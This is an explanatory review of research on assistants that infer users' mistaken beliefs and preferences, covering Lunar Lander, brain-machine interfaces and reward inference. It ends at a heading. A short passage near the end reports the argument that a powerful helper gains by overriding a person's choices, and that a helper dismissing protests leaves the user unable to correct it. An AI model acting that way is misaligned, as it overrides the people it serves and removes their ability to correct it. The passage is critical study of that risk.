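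Reddy and colleagues call their algorithm inverse soft Q-learning. It starts from training tasks for which the assistant knows the rewards, and it adjusts the internal model T together with a separate soft Q function for each task. The Q functions should make the recorded actions as probable as possible, so the algorithm minimizes

−Σ log π_i(a | s)

over all recorded steps of every task i. By itself this would reveal nothing about the player's physics, because the algorithm could give a high Q to whatever the player did. So each Q function must also satisfy the soft Bellman equation, using that task's rewards and the one T that all the tasks share. In other words, the soft Bellman error has to be zero for every state and action:

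δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − average of [R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)] under T

With this constraint, the algorithm can give the player's taps a high Q only by finding a T under which taps lead to good outcomes. In practice, it allows small violations of the constraint, with a penalty proportional to the square of each one. In games where position varies continuously, the algorithm can't check every state, so it checks a random sample and uses a T that predicts a single next state.

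The method assumes that the assistant already knows the real dynamics and that the player's internal model doesn't change, so it doesn't cover players who are still learning. Reddy and colleagues think the second assumption is reasonable for people who have had some practice with a remote-controlled robot but still find it awkward to control.

Even with the constraint, several internal models may explain the same play equally well. If the flag is always on cell 9, a player who thinks a tap takes the cart straight there has as much reason to tap as one who thinks it moves the cart one cell. Reddy and colleagues therefore record play on several tasks. If the player also taps when the flag is on cell 4, a belief that taps lead to cell 9 no longer explains their play.

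They also try a second safeguard, the action intent prior, which limits how strange the player's beliefs can be. It assumes that any result the player expects is one that some real action could produce from the same state:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) × f(a_int | s, a)

Here a_int is the action the player would have taken if they had known the real dynamics perfectly, and f is the probability that a player who takes action a intended a_int. The algorithm learns f and calculates T from it. For the cart, it would learn that "tap" means "nudge".

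Reddy and colleagues first tried the algorithm on simulated players. They chose the players' false beliefs, so they could check the algorithm's inferences against them. One kind of player moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the four direction keys mixed up, so that "left" might move it down. The algorithm recovered the mix-up well when it was the same all over the grid and less well when it varied from place to place. Accuracy generally improved with more training tasks. The action intent prior helped in some cases when the mix-up was uniform and had mixed effects when it varied. The algorithm had 1,000 demonstrations of each task, far more than a human player would be willing to play.

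Another simulated player steered a point with arrow keys. It believed that the point had no inertia and that the keys set its velocity, when they set its acceleration, so the player swung back and forth around the target or went out of bounds. The algorithm found both mistakes, and with assistance the player tended to go directly to the target.

### From the expected result to a real action

Once it has an internal model, the assistant can help with a task that nobody has described to it. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real transfer. When the player acts, the assistant uses the internal model to predict the next state that the player expects. It then carries out the real action whose outcome is closest to that expectation:

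action = the a that minimizes KL( T(s′ | s, a_player) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when the real action makes the expected outcomes unlikely. In the cart game, suppose that each action sometimes misfires, with these invented probabilities:

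| | Stays put | Moves one cell | Moves two cells | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the player expects from a tap | 5% | 90% | 5% | |
| Real nudge | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Real tap | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.46 |
| Real wait | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.98 |

The assistant replaces the tap with a nudge, and the cart will probably stop on the flag. To the player, the tap appears to have moved the cart one cell, as expected.

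Suppose the cart has no nudge, so no available action is likely to move it one cell. Of the two actions left, the real tap has the lower divergence, but only because it has a 5% chance of misfiring and moving the cart exactly one cell, against 1% for waiting. The assistant therefore chooses the tap, and the cart overshoots just as it would have without help. The formula compares probabilities and ignores distance and danger, so the choice would be the same if the cell beyond the flag were a cliff. If the actions never misfired, neither could move the cart one cell, so both divergences would be infinite and the formula would not give an answer.

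After overshooting, the player flips the switch and taps again, which takes the cart back to where it started. The cart can keep crossing the flag this way indefinitely. No assistant could reliably stop it on the flag, because the flag is one cell away and the cart moves two cells at a time, so the only useful help would be to correct the player. But if the flag were two cells away, the same tap would land on it a turn earlier than the player expected. The assistant cannot tell these cases apart, because it estimates where the player expects to be next, not the intended goal.

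The action intent prior makes the problem harder to notice. If each of a player's actions stands for exactly one real action, the assistant can always find a perfect match. But if a player expects a cart to move one cell when it can only move two at a time, the prior cannot represent that belief, so the assistant will attribute a different one to them.

### Twelve players

Reddy and colleagues tested the assistant with 12 people, whose average age was 24. Each read the rules, practised for 9 to 18 games, and then played 45 games with assistance and 45 without. The order varied between players so that practice would not favour either condition. The landing site was one of nine, and the craft responded to six commands.

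Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The algorithm searched for the settings under which the players' unassisted games would have been closest to good play. Game speed mattered much more than the other six, so the reported search varied only speed and left the others at their normal values. The best fit was a slower game than the real one. Slower speed means smaller forces at each step, which is consistent with the impression that players underestimate gravity.

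Some players had assistance first, so the assistant had none of their unassisted games to learn from. It therefore used a model the researchers had fitted to the unassisted games of all the earlier players. After each player finished both conditions, the researchers fitted a model to that player's games alone and checked that it was the same as the one the assistant had used.

With assistance, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. The appendix plots both rates for each player and doesn't state the averages, but it gives the test statistics, F(1,11) = 109.58 for success and 126.33 for crashes. With only two conditions, these imply that the average improvement was about three times the standard deviation of the individual improvements, so nearly every player must have benefited.

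The players also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

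All of these differences are significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". That is odd, because the statement was literally true in the unassisted games and often false in the assisted ones, where the assistant could replace any command. The players seem to have judged by whether the craft did what they wanted. The assisted players still crashed, and their average rating of 3.00 in the last row is on the "disagree" side of the scale.

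The players' rating of how well they understood the physics should worry anyone who wants people to learn. The physics had not changed, and nobody had explained it. If Reddy and colleagues are right about what the players believed, the assistant made the craft behave more as they expected, and they took this as a sign that they understood the physics. They may have been no better prepared to fly without the assistant.

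### Did the players have a false belief?

The study makes a good case that the assistant helps. Whether it helps by finding a false belief is less certain.

The assisted craft moved 30% more slowly. A model with a slow game speed predicts that the craft will fall and drift only a little at each step, so the assistant will tend to pick commands that hold it back. Almost anyone would find a slower craft easier to land, even an expert with perfect beliefs about gravity. Players also switched between actions far more often with assistance, 84 times a minute compared with 18 without it, and Reddy and colleagues think this helped them stabilize the craft. But the slower craft may have given them time to do so. A comparison group whose assistant slowed the craft without modeling their beliefs would have shown how much of the improvement came from the slowing alone.

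In a related project, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a "copilot" for the same game by trial and error, without assuming known dynamics, a known set of possible goals or a model of how people choose their actions. Reddy's dissertation, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), covers both projects and reports that players also switched between actions more quickly with this copilot than on their own. Twelve players gave it an average of 6.17 out of 7 for helping them avoid crashes. Faster switching and fewer crashes are therefore not signs that an assistant has inferred what a player believes.

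Slow reactions could also produce the same estimate. Suppose a player knows exactly how hard gravity pulls but fires the engine a third of a second late. The burn would have been better timed in a slower game, so the algorithm would infer that the player believes the game is slow. It can't represent a delay between deciding and acting, and it attributes any error it can't explain as random to the player's beliefs.

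Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that a person knows the real dynamics but plans with a simplified version, because the full one is too much to calculate in the time available. A driver may judge a turn as if the road were flat without believing that it is. Such a player would act the same way as one with a false belief. The difference hardly matters if the assistant only works around the error, since the player expects the same next state either way. It matters a great deal if the assistant is meant to correct the player, because telling players how strong gravity is won't help if they already know and can't keep up.

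The model was also too small to capture much about any one player. Reddy and colleagues put the limit at seven parameters for their continuous tasks, and say that more would need better safeguards than theirs. In Lunar Lander, the result came down to one number, which suited all 12 players. Perhaps they all had the same mistaken physics, such as ignoring inertia, but they also all had limited reaction time, which could explain the shared number instead.

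In the dissertation, Reddy also tries correcting players' mistaken beliefs about the current state of the craft by changing what they see, without altering their commands. An assistant learns how each player reads the instruments, then displays whatever reading will give that player an accurate belief. In Lunar Lander, it tended to exaggerate the reading on the tilt indicator, by an amount that differed between players, and players kept the craft more level. Reddy suggests that people may underestimate tilt. If so, the false reading corrects their belief, but it would mislead a player who later learned to read the indicator properly, at least until the assistant detected the change.

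### Reading the error from the brain

Before the Lunar Lander study, *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) proposed a method for fitting an internal model to someone's control of a machine when the experimenter knows the subject's goal. The method requires linear dynamics, unlike the later algorithm. But when Golub, Chase and Yu applied their method to brain recordings, they obtained stronger evidence that such models explain real mistakes.

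In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) had two rhesus monkeys steer a cursor to a target on a screen using a brain–machine interface. Electrodes recorded the activity of tens of neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement, and a computer turned that activity into cursor movements. This setup suits the question well because the experimenters write the rule that connects neurons to cursor, so they know the real dynamics exactly.

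The monkeys succeeded in nearly 100% of trials and took less than a second on average. Still, the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path, and the usual explanations were random noise in the nervous system or a loss of interest.

Signals from the eye take 100 milliseconds to reach the motor areas in one monkey and 133 in the other, so a monkey never sees where the cursor is now. It has to predict the cursor's position from its own recent commands. Golub and colleagues assumed that at each moment the monkey aims straight at the target from the predicted position. They then modeled the monkey's idea of how its neurons move the cursor as a linear rule, and looked for the rule under which the recorded activity best fits that assumption.

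According to the fitted models, the monkeys were aiming at the target nearly all the time, even when the cursor wandered. On trials that the researchers had not used for the fitting, the mismatch between the monkey's internal model and the real rule explained about 65% of the cursor's errors (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). These errors came from sensible commands based on a slightly wrong idea of the controls, rather than from lapses.

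A fitted model often makes behaviour look more purposeful than the real rule does, because it is fitted to do so. Golub and colleagues tested for this by simulating monkeys with correct internal models and realistic noise. Commands from these simulated monkeys had larger errors under the fitted model than under the real rule, the opposite of what the recordings showed. The Lunar Lander study has no comparable test for its human players.

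Another of their checks is relevant to assistants that see only a player's commands. When Golub and colleagues fitted internal models to cursor movements instead of neural activity, the models explained almost none of the errors. The information was in the pattern across many neurons, and most of it is lost when the computer reduces that pattern to a direction and a speed. The researchers conclude that behaviour alone might not have revealed the mismatch. Lunar Lander players reveal even less at each moment, just one of six commands. But the players' errors were much larger than the monkeys', and a coarse signal may be enough to find a large mistake such as the wrong game speed.

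### When the hand slips

A person can also issue the wrong command while knowing exactly how the machine works. Some people with severe motor impairments drive a wheelchair or robot by sipping and puffing on a straw. A soft puff and a hard puff are different commands, and fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn one into the other.

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, deal with this by separating the puff a person meant to give from the puff the device measured. Their assistant calculates what the person was trying to make the robot do:

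P(task action | measured puff) ∝ P(task action) × Σ P(measured puff | intended puff) × P(intended puff | task action)

The sum covers every puff the person might have intended. Its first factor describes slips, such as how often this person's hard puffs come out soft. The second describes what the person thinks each puff does, so the formula leaves some room for a false belief about the controls. Gopinath and colleagues measured both factors for each participant. To measure slips, they asked participants to give the puff named on a screen. To measure beliefs, they showed participants an action and asked them to choose the puff for it. But participants had to practise the controls until they were reasonably proficient, so most of the errors left to correct in the experiment were slips.

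The assistant steps in only if the inferred command differs from the measured one and the inference is certain enough. Otherwise, it passes the person's command through unchanged. It measures certainty by the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one action is much more likely than the others. Gopinath and colleagues point out that Reddy's assistant has no such threshold and always issues the command it infers.

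Ten people used the straw to steer a simulated robot along set paths, with each of two assistants and with no assistant. The "corrective" assistant replaced an unintended command with the one it inferred the person meant, which this report calls acting around the error. The "filtering" assistant only blocked the unintended command.

Participants finished fastest and succeeded most often when the assistant replaced their commands, and they strongly preferred this. Blocking made them slower than no help at all. The straw cycles through the robot's modes of movement in either direction, so unassisted participants could reach the right mode either way. The blocking assistant allowed only the shortest way, so people had to stop and think. In successful trials, participants with either assistant made only the minimum five mode changes, while unassisted participants made up to three times as many.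 This is partly because the assistants had the set path in advance and could identify the right mode change. Helping a person at home would be harder because they might be going anywhere.

Gopinath and colleagues still see a use for blocking. When the filter blocks a command, the person notices that something went wrong and can learn from it, whereas replacing the command works without their noticing. The researchers would use replacement for crossing a street in a wheelchair and blocking for rehabilitation. This is a version of the choice between working around an error and correcting it, although the filter doesn't show the person what the error was.

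### Shared autonomy since then

Both assistants use shared autonomy, in which a person's input and a machine's decisions jointly determine what a device does. Most recent work in the field deals with uncertainty about the user's goal. According to the overview *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), many systems assign probabilities to the user's possible goals and choose the actions that best advance the likely one. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) improves on this by training a system to infer the goal and decide how much to help at the same time, so that a robot arm might help only a little while someone reaches and much more when they grasp a small pill bottle. The user is not wrong about how the arm moves in either case.

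Recent systems that model the operator's errors often treat them as noise. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes a controller for walking robots that adjusts its estimate of what the operator values while the operator drives. It uses the robot's real dynamics to predict where the operator's command would take the robot, and assumes that operators mostly choose well, with random lapses. If an operator consistently misjudged the robot's momentum, the controller would infer that they cared less about obstacles.

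Unlike the Lunar Lander assistant, other projects try to keep the person informed. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) considers a robot arm that has guessed its user wants a tissue, when the shortest path to the tissue could equally lead to a cup. The arm moves in a way that makes its guess obvious, so the user can object early. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) goes further and assumes that the user has a mental model of the world and of what the robot can do. When the user's model differs from the robot's, the system tries to reconcile them instead of silently compensating. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), Kolb, Garg and colleagues have a robot estimate what a human teammate believes about a household as the two move through it. The robot uses this estimate to decide when to help.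 These beliefs, like Alice's, are about the state of the world rather than its dynamics.

The September 2026 simulation *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* is closer to the 2018 method, since its controller infers the operator's type and adapts to it. The types differ in how much weight they give to different sensory cues. With 200 synthetic operators in each scenario, the benefit was 0.92 on the study's scale when the controller's model of the operators was right. It fell to 0.06 when the controller treated an uninformative signal as reliable evidence of the operator's type. Telling the controller that the signal was uninformative brought the benefit back to 0.64, so the controller could still help without complete knowledge of its operators.

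## Telling a false belief from an unusual preference

The Lunar Lander assistant could infer what players believed about the game's physics because their goal, to land between the flags, was known. A helper in a kitchen or on the street usually has to infer both what a person believes and what they want from the same few actions, like someone watching Harold at the locked library.

### A walk to a closed café

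Omar sets off across the park towards a café that is closed today. He may want coffee and think the café is open, or he may want the walk and be heading for the café because he always turns round there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would take this path with probability 0.9 in either case, but with probability 0.05 if he wanted coffee and knew the café was closed.

A helper initially thinks that Omar is equally likely to want coffee or the walk, and is 90% sure that he thinks the café is open. Once he sets off, the product for wanting coffee and being mistaken is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The product for wanting the walk, whatever he believes about the café, is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The product for wanting coffee and knowing that the café is closed is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the top row of the table. The other rows show what different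 helpers would conclude from the same walk.

| Beforehand: wants coffee | Beforehand: thinks it is open | After: wants coffee, mistaken | After: wants coffee, knows it is closed | After: wants the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 47% | under 1% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 1% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% | 4% | 87% |
| 90% | 10% | 38% | 19% | 43% |

So the chance that Omar has set off by mistake ranges from 9% to 89%, depending on what the helper assumed before he left. The walk is evidence against only one possibility, that he wants coffee and knows the café is closed. It doesn't help distinguish the mistaken coffee drinker from the contented walker, because both would have taken the same path. In the top row, the odds between them are 9 to 10 both before and after he sets off.

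To tell the two explanations apart, the helper needs to observe something that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a man who wanted coffee and found the door locked would go on to another café with probability 0.8, and a man out for a walk would do so with probability 0.05. If Omar heads for another café, the odds that he was mistaken rise by a factor of 16, to about 14 to 1. If the helper had seen him read the closing notice, as in the third row, the odds would have started at 1 to 10 and risen only to 8 to 5.

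By then Omar has already made the trip. If the café stays shut all week, the helper can also watch what he does the next morning, when he knows about the closure. If he sets off again, he probably wants the walk. To find out sooner, the helper can tell him about the closure before he first leaves and see whether he still goes. Both tests work because Omar's belief about the café changes while his preference stays the same.

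### What onlookers make of a detour

An onlooker faces the same problem with the hungry student who walked past a Korean food truck, looked behind a building and came back. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested how people solve it in their paper *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. They varied which trucks had come, where the buildings stood, where the student started and which path he took. Sixteen people watched the animations, which also showed how much of the campus the student could see at each step. The viewers rated how much he liked each truck and what he had originally thought was parked behind the building.

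The model that Baker and colleagues compared with these ratings adds a step to the inverse planning used for Alice's reach. Alice's helper simply assigned a probability to her false belief. This model works out how the student's belief changes as new parts of the scene come into view:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, scene | actions) ∝ P(actions | later belief, desires) × P(later belief | percepts, earlier belief) × P(percepts | scene) × P(earlier belief, desires, scene)

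The percepts are what the student sees. The model assumes that he notices everything in his line of sight and updates his beliefs rationally. We can therefore infer his beliefs from both what he could see and what he then does.

An onlooker learns little if the student goes straight to the Korean truck. He may love Korean food, or he may doubt that anything better is parked out of sight. If he checks the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there and turns back, both the participants and the model can infer how he ranks all three trucks. If the far spot is empty, they still conclude that he hoped for a different truck but can't tell which.

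The researchers also tested three simpler models. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and another assumed that walking took no effort. The third left out his mental states and predicted the ratings from his movements towards or away from each truck. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments.

| Model | What he likes | What he believed | Where the carts are |
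|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row matters most for a helper. A model that assumes the student has no false beliefs can't infer what he believed, and it also does worse at inferring what he likes. The movement cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers had fitted ten weights to the judgments. The cues' predictions also fell into two clumps, whereas people's ratings were more finely graded.

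The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 176 people knew the customer's order of preference among three food carts but could not see where the carts were. They inferred the locations from the customer's path. When onlookers know what someone wants, that person's movements are good evidence of what the person has seen.

These correlations measure agreement with other onlookers. They can't measure accuracy, because the student is a triangle on a screen and there is no fact about what he wanted. The researchers also left out five of their 78 scenes because no rational plan would produce them, and they suggest that people may think others are more rational than they are.

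### When the person is tempted

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied irrational behaviour in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their model allows for both false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation by dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. When k is large, a nearby doughnut can outweigh a better lunch further away. A "naive" person sets off for the vegetarian café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

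In one scene, a person takes the longer route, which leads past a closed noodle shop. They may be avoiding doughnuts, or they may have hoped for noodles. According to the model, if they were confident that the shop was open, they probably like noodles a great deal. If they knew it was closed, the route is equally likely whether they love noodles or hate them, so it is no evidence of their taste.

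When 40 participants explained the detour in their own words, they drew on the same explanations, mentioning false beliefs and plain preferences more often than avoiding temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly. In another experiment, 120 participants knew that the person's knowledge was accurate and had already seen the person choose the vegetarian café twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

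In another test, someone ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at the vegetarian café. The model assigned a 59% probability that this person really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is not clearly a majority, but it suggests that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most.

### Learning what someone wants from their mistakes

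Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of learning a person's reward function from their actions. The standard methods assume that the person knows the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues tested what happens when that is false, using the simulated players with mixed-up direction keys. A player who wants to reach a square below, and believes that the left key moves down, will press left and move left instead of down. A learner that assumes the player knows the keys will try to explain the move by a reward on the left.

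The researchers scored each learner by computing the best behaviour for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the player's true reward that behaviour would earn. The standard method failed. The researchers then estimated the player's internal model from tasks with known rewards and gave that model to the same method. With only this change to what it assumed the player believed, the method learned accurate rewards.

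They also tried inferring the rewards and the internal model together, by adapting a method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016). The adapted method did better than chance but much worse than their own two-stage method.

The original method had worked well when the expert's beliefs about the dynamics were assumed to be correct. In its main test, a simulated expert crosses a landscape where steps go as intended 80% of the time in open country but only 30% of the time in the forest. An expert who goes round the forest either finds it unpleasant or expects to stray there. Herman and colleagues' equations allowed the expert's beliefs to differ from the real dynamics, but their experiment set the two equal. Every step that went astray was therefore evidence of what the expert believed as well as of what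 the forest was like. Reddy and colleagues' adaptation let the beliefs differ from reality, so the outcomes of the steps no longer revealed what the expert believed.

Reddy and colleagues report a similar difficulty. Their algorithm can in principle learn an internal model when the rewards are unknown, but in practice this usually proved too hard. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general reason, showing that either a higher reward at a place or more optimism about reaching it can explain the same choice. Without some further constraint, a learner cannot tell a high reward from false optimism.

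The more a false belief changes what a person does, the more it distorts the rewards inferred from their behavior. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often their moves went astray. The error in the inferred rewards closely followed the gap between how these people acted and how the learner expected them to act, and followed the size of the mistaken belief less closely. A helper can therefore ignore a false belief that hardly affects someone's choices, at least when learning their preferences.

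### When people rate a robot they misunderstand

False beliefs can also mislead a robot that learns from people's ratings. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it sensibly stays out of the living room. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty.

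Their method infers the person's preferences and their beliefs about the robot together. It assumes that people imagine how they would run the robot, given what they want and what they think its actions do, and rate it higher the closer it comes to that. In a simulation, one corner of a grid was desirable and another undesirable, and the simulated rater thought "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. Two learners that assumed the rater's beliefs were accurate inferred nearly the opposite of the rater's actual preferences. This happened because a rater who wants the robot at the top and thinks "down" takes it there will approve of "down", as will a well-informed rater who wants it at the bottom.

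Gong and Zhang's method inferred rewards that were 12.2 units from the true ones, and another adaptation of Herman's method was off by 16.4. The learners that assumed accurate beliefs were off by 23.3 and 26.7.

The researchers then asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee and can carry an umbrella in the rain, which risks spilling the coffee. Some participants saw a wheeled robot and others a humanoid, with 12 usable responses for each. On a five-point scale, people rated the humanoid as more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92), although the researchers had decided it would spill less. They also minded more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The method recovered both differences from the ratings alone. A version that assumed people's beliefs were accurate inferred that they minded less about the humanoid getting wet.

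With so few people, the differences in the questionnaire are only just significant, and they are differences between groups, so they don't show that the method can be used to infer an individual's beliefs. Gong and Zhang also acknowledge that more than one combination of preferences and beliefs can fit the ratings, and that the method relies on assumptions about the form of the answer.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

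Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty does not go away with more data. They assume an observer who knows the environment and exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer has to split this behaviour into a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and false beliefs. A split is acceptable if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly the observed behaviour.

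If the planner can be any rule at all, then every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs that behaviour. So whatever a helper does, there is at least one fitting reward function under which its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible result, is at least half the worst regret any course of action could produce.

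A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and show that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations of Omar's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- He wants nothing, and just does what he does.
- He values each step he takes for its own sake and never thinks beyond it.
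- He hates each step he takes and always chooses what he hates most.

All three need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any correct explanation has to reproduce anyway. The sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which Omar dislikes coffee as much as he seemed to like it and plans to get what he least wants. Reversing both his preferences and his planning makes the program barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

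They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. Even if the conjecture is wrong, that explanation is at best as simple as the absurd ones.

Their appendix contains an extreme version of the café problem. A poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two explanations attribute exactly opposite preferences to her. In practice, an observer could distinguish them by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but only if the observer already assumes that she is trying to get what she wants.

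### What gets past the result

The observation at the café door worked because the helper considered only explanations in which Omar was roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of restriction a normative assumption, and argue that no amount of observation can supply one. They believe that people share many normative assumptions, which would explain why onlookers so often agree about what someone wants. Each method in this section adds a normative assumption, and usually some extra information.

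Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known rewards, so they had to infer only the planner. They assumed that the player acts near-optimally under one internal model that stays the same from task to task. Without these restrictions, the planner could include a false belief about the keys in the practice games and a different false belief the next day.

Priors also help distinguish a false belief from an unusual preference, though less strictly. Most people who walk to a café want something from it, and most people who have just read a closing notice know that the café is closed. Unlike a general preference for short explanations, these priors are claims about people, and they can be wrong about an unusual person.

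Asking Omar may be the easiest way to find out whether he wants coffee. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, though, his answer is just more behaviour, and it would also fit a planner that makes him always say the opposite of what he means. The helper therefore has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is usually safe for a question about coffee, but less so for questions about how rational someone is or what they value overall, since people's answers can depend on the order of the questions.

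Records of what a person saw are useful because they are evidence about the person's beliefs that doesn't come from the person's choices. In the food-truck model, this evidence is the student's line of sight. To use it, the helper only needs to assume that people tend to notice what is in front of them and believe it. That is why seeing Omar read the notice changed the table so much.

Gong and Zhang argue that the impossibility result covers only cases where the planning process is unknown. If the helper assumes a particular way that people turn wants and beliefs into actions, it can rule out the absurd explanations. But they agree that the helper must still tell preferences from beliefs. Omar's walk is an example, since he was roughly rational under every explanation in the table.

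### Getting it wrong in each direction

A helper that mistakes a false belief for a preference goes along with the mistake and then learns the wrong lesson from it. It may decide that Omar likes walking to the café for its own sake, stop mentioning closures, and plan his mornings around the walk. The error spreads to other decisions because helpers learn preferences in order to use them in new situations. More data may only make the helper more confident in its error. With the reversed controls, each approving rating for "down" looked like further evidence that the rater wanted the robot at the bottom.

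If the helper mistakes a preference for a false belief, it interferes with someone who was getting what they wanted. Telling Omar that the café is closed takes only a moment of his time, but driving him to another café deprives him of his walk. If he protests and the helper attributes the protest to the same confusion, he has no way to correct the helper's mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe where this could lead if the helper were very powerful. In their model, a helper that knows the true reward function of a person who isn't perfectly rational always gains by overriding that person's choices, because it can choose better. They add that the model cannot yet represent self-determination, so Omar's wish to decide for himself would not count against the helper taking over.

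## A robot arm that teaches its operator

The Lunar Lander assistant changed players' commands but didn't correct their mistaken beliefs about the physics. An assistant could instead try to change the operator's beliefs, so that they can control the machine as it really is. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) describe a robot arm that does this without explaining anything. People learn how a machine moves by watching how it responds to their commands, so the robot alters some of its movements to make this easier to learn.

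### Showing people a bigger mistake

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator points to where an arm should go, and a weak motor makes every movement drift 2 cm to the left. The operator starts out believing that there is no drift. After each movement, they shift their estimate a quarter of the way towards the drift they have just seen:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.25 × (drift seen − old estimate)

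The table shows the operator's estimate, in centimetres, under three kinds of help.

| After movement | No help | Robot cancels the drift | Robot exaggerates the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 (saw 4) |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.75 (saw 4) |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0 | 2.00 (saw 2.75) |

Without help, the operator needs 11 movements to estimate the drift to within a millimetre. If the robot cancels the drift, the operator never sees it and so never learns about it. If the robot exaggerates the drift and stops at the right moment, the operator has the correct estimate after three movements.

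But the robot needs an accurate estimate of how fast the operator learns. Someone who shifts their estimate halfway each time would put the drift at almost 2.9 cm after the same three lessons. Practising alone, they would have reached 1.75 cm, which is much closer to the true drift.

### Learning how someone learns

Tian and colleagues therefore model the person's learning as a dynamical system, meaning something whose state changes over time according to a rule. The state in this case is the internal model, written θ:

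θ at the next step = f(θ at the start, everything that has happened so far)

The record of what has happened includes the arm's positions and the person's commands. The drift formula is a simple example of f. Researchers have proposed many others, such as Bayesian updating. Tian and colleagues did not want to commit to one, so they represent f with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and fit it to records of people controlling an unfamiliar robot.

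Nobody can observe θ, so the fitting relies on inverse planning and looks for the f that makes the recorded commands most probable:

maximize Σ log P(command at step t | position at t, θ at t)

Reddy and colleagues looked for one internal model that explained all of a player's actions. Here the operator's internal model can change at every step, so in principle the algorithm has to solve a new planning problem each time. Tian and colleagues make this manageable by assuming that the machine's movements are linear in its position and the command, and that the penalty grows with the squares of the distance from the target and the effort. Control theory has a formula for the best command under those assumptions. The formula also shows how a small change in belief would change the command, which the algorithm needs to improve its estimate of f.

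The model also simplifies people by assuming that they don't take the robot's contribution into account when they plan, and that they never try a movement just to see what will happen.

To plan its lessons, the robot treats the person's internal model as part of the situation, which its actions can change. In the teaching experiments, its reward at each step is

−(distance between the person's model and the true one)² − (distance between the executed command and the person's command)²

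So the robot is rewarded for making the person's beliefs accurate and penalized for interfering. The executed command is the average of the person's command and the robot's. The formula doesn't reward finishing the current task well, which was the purpose of the Lunar Lander assistant.

### Simulated learners

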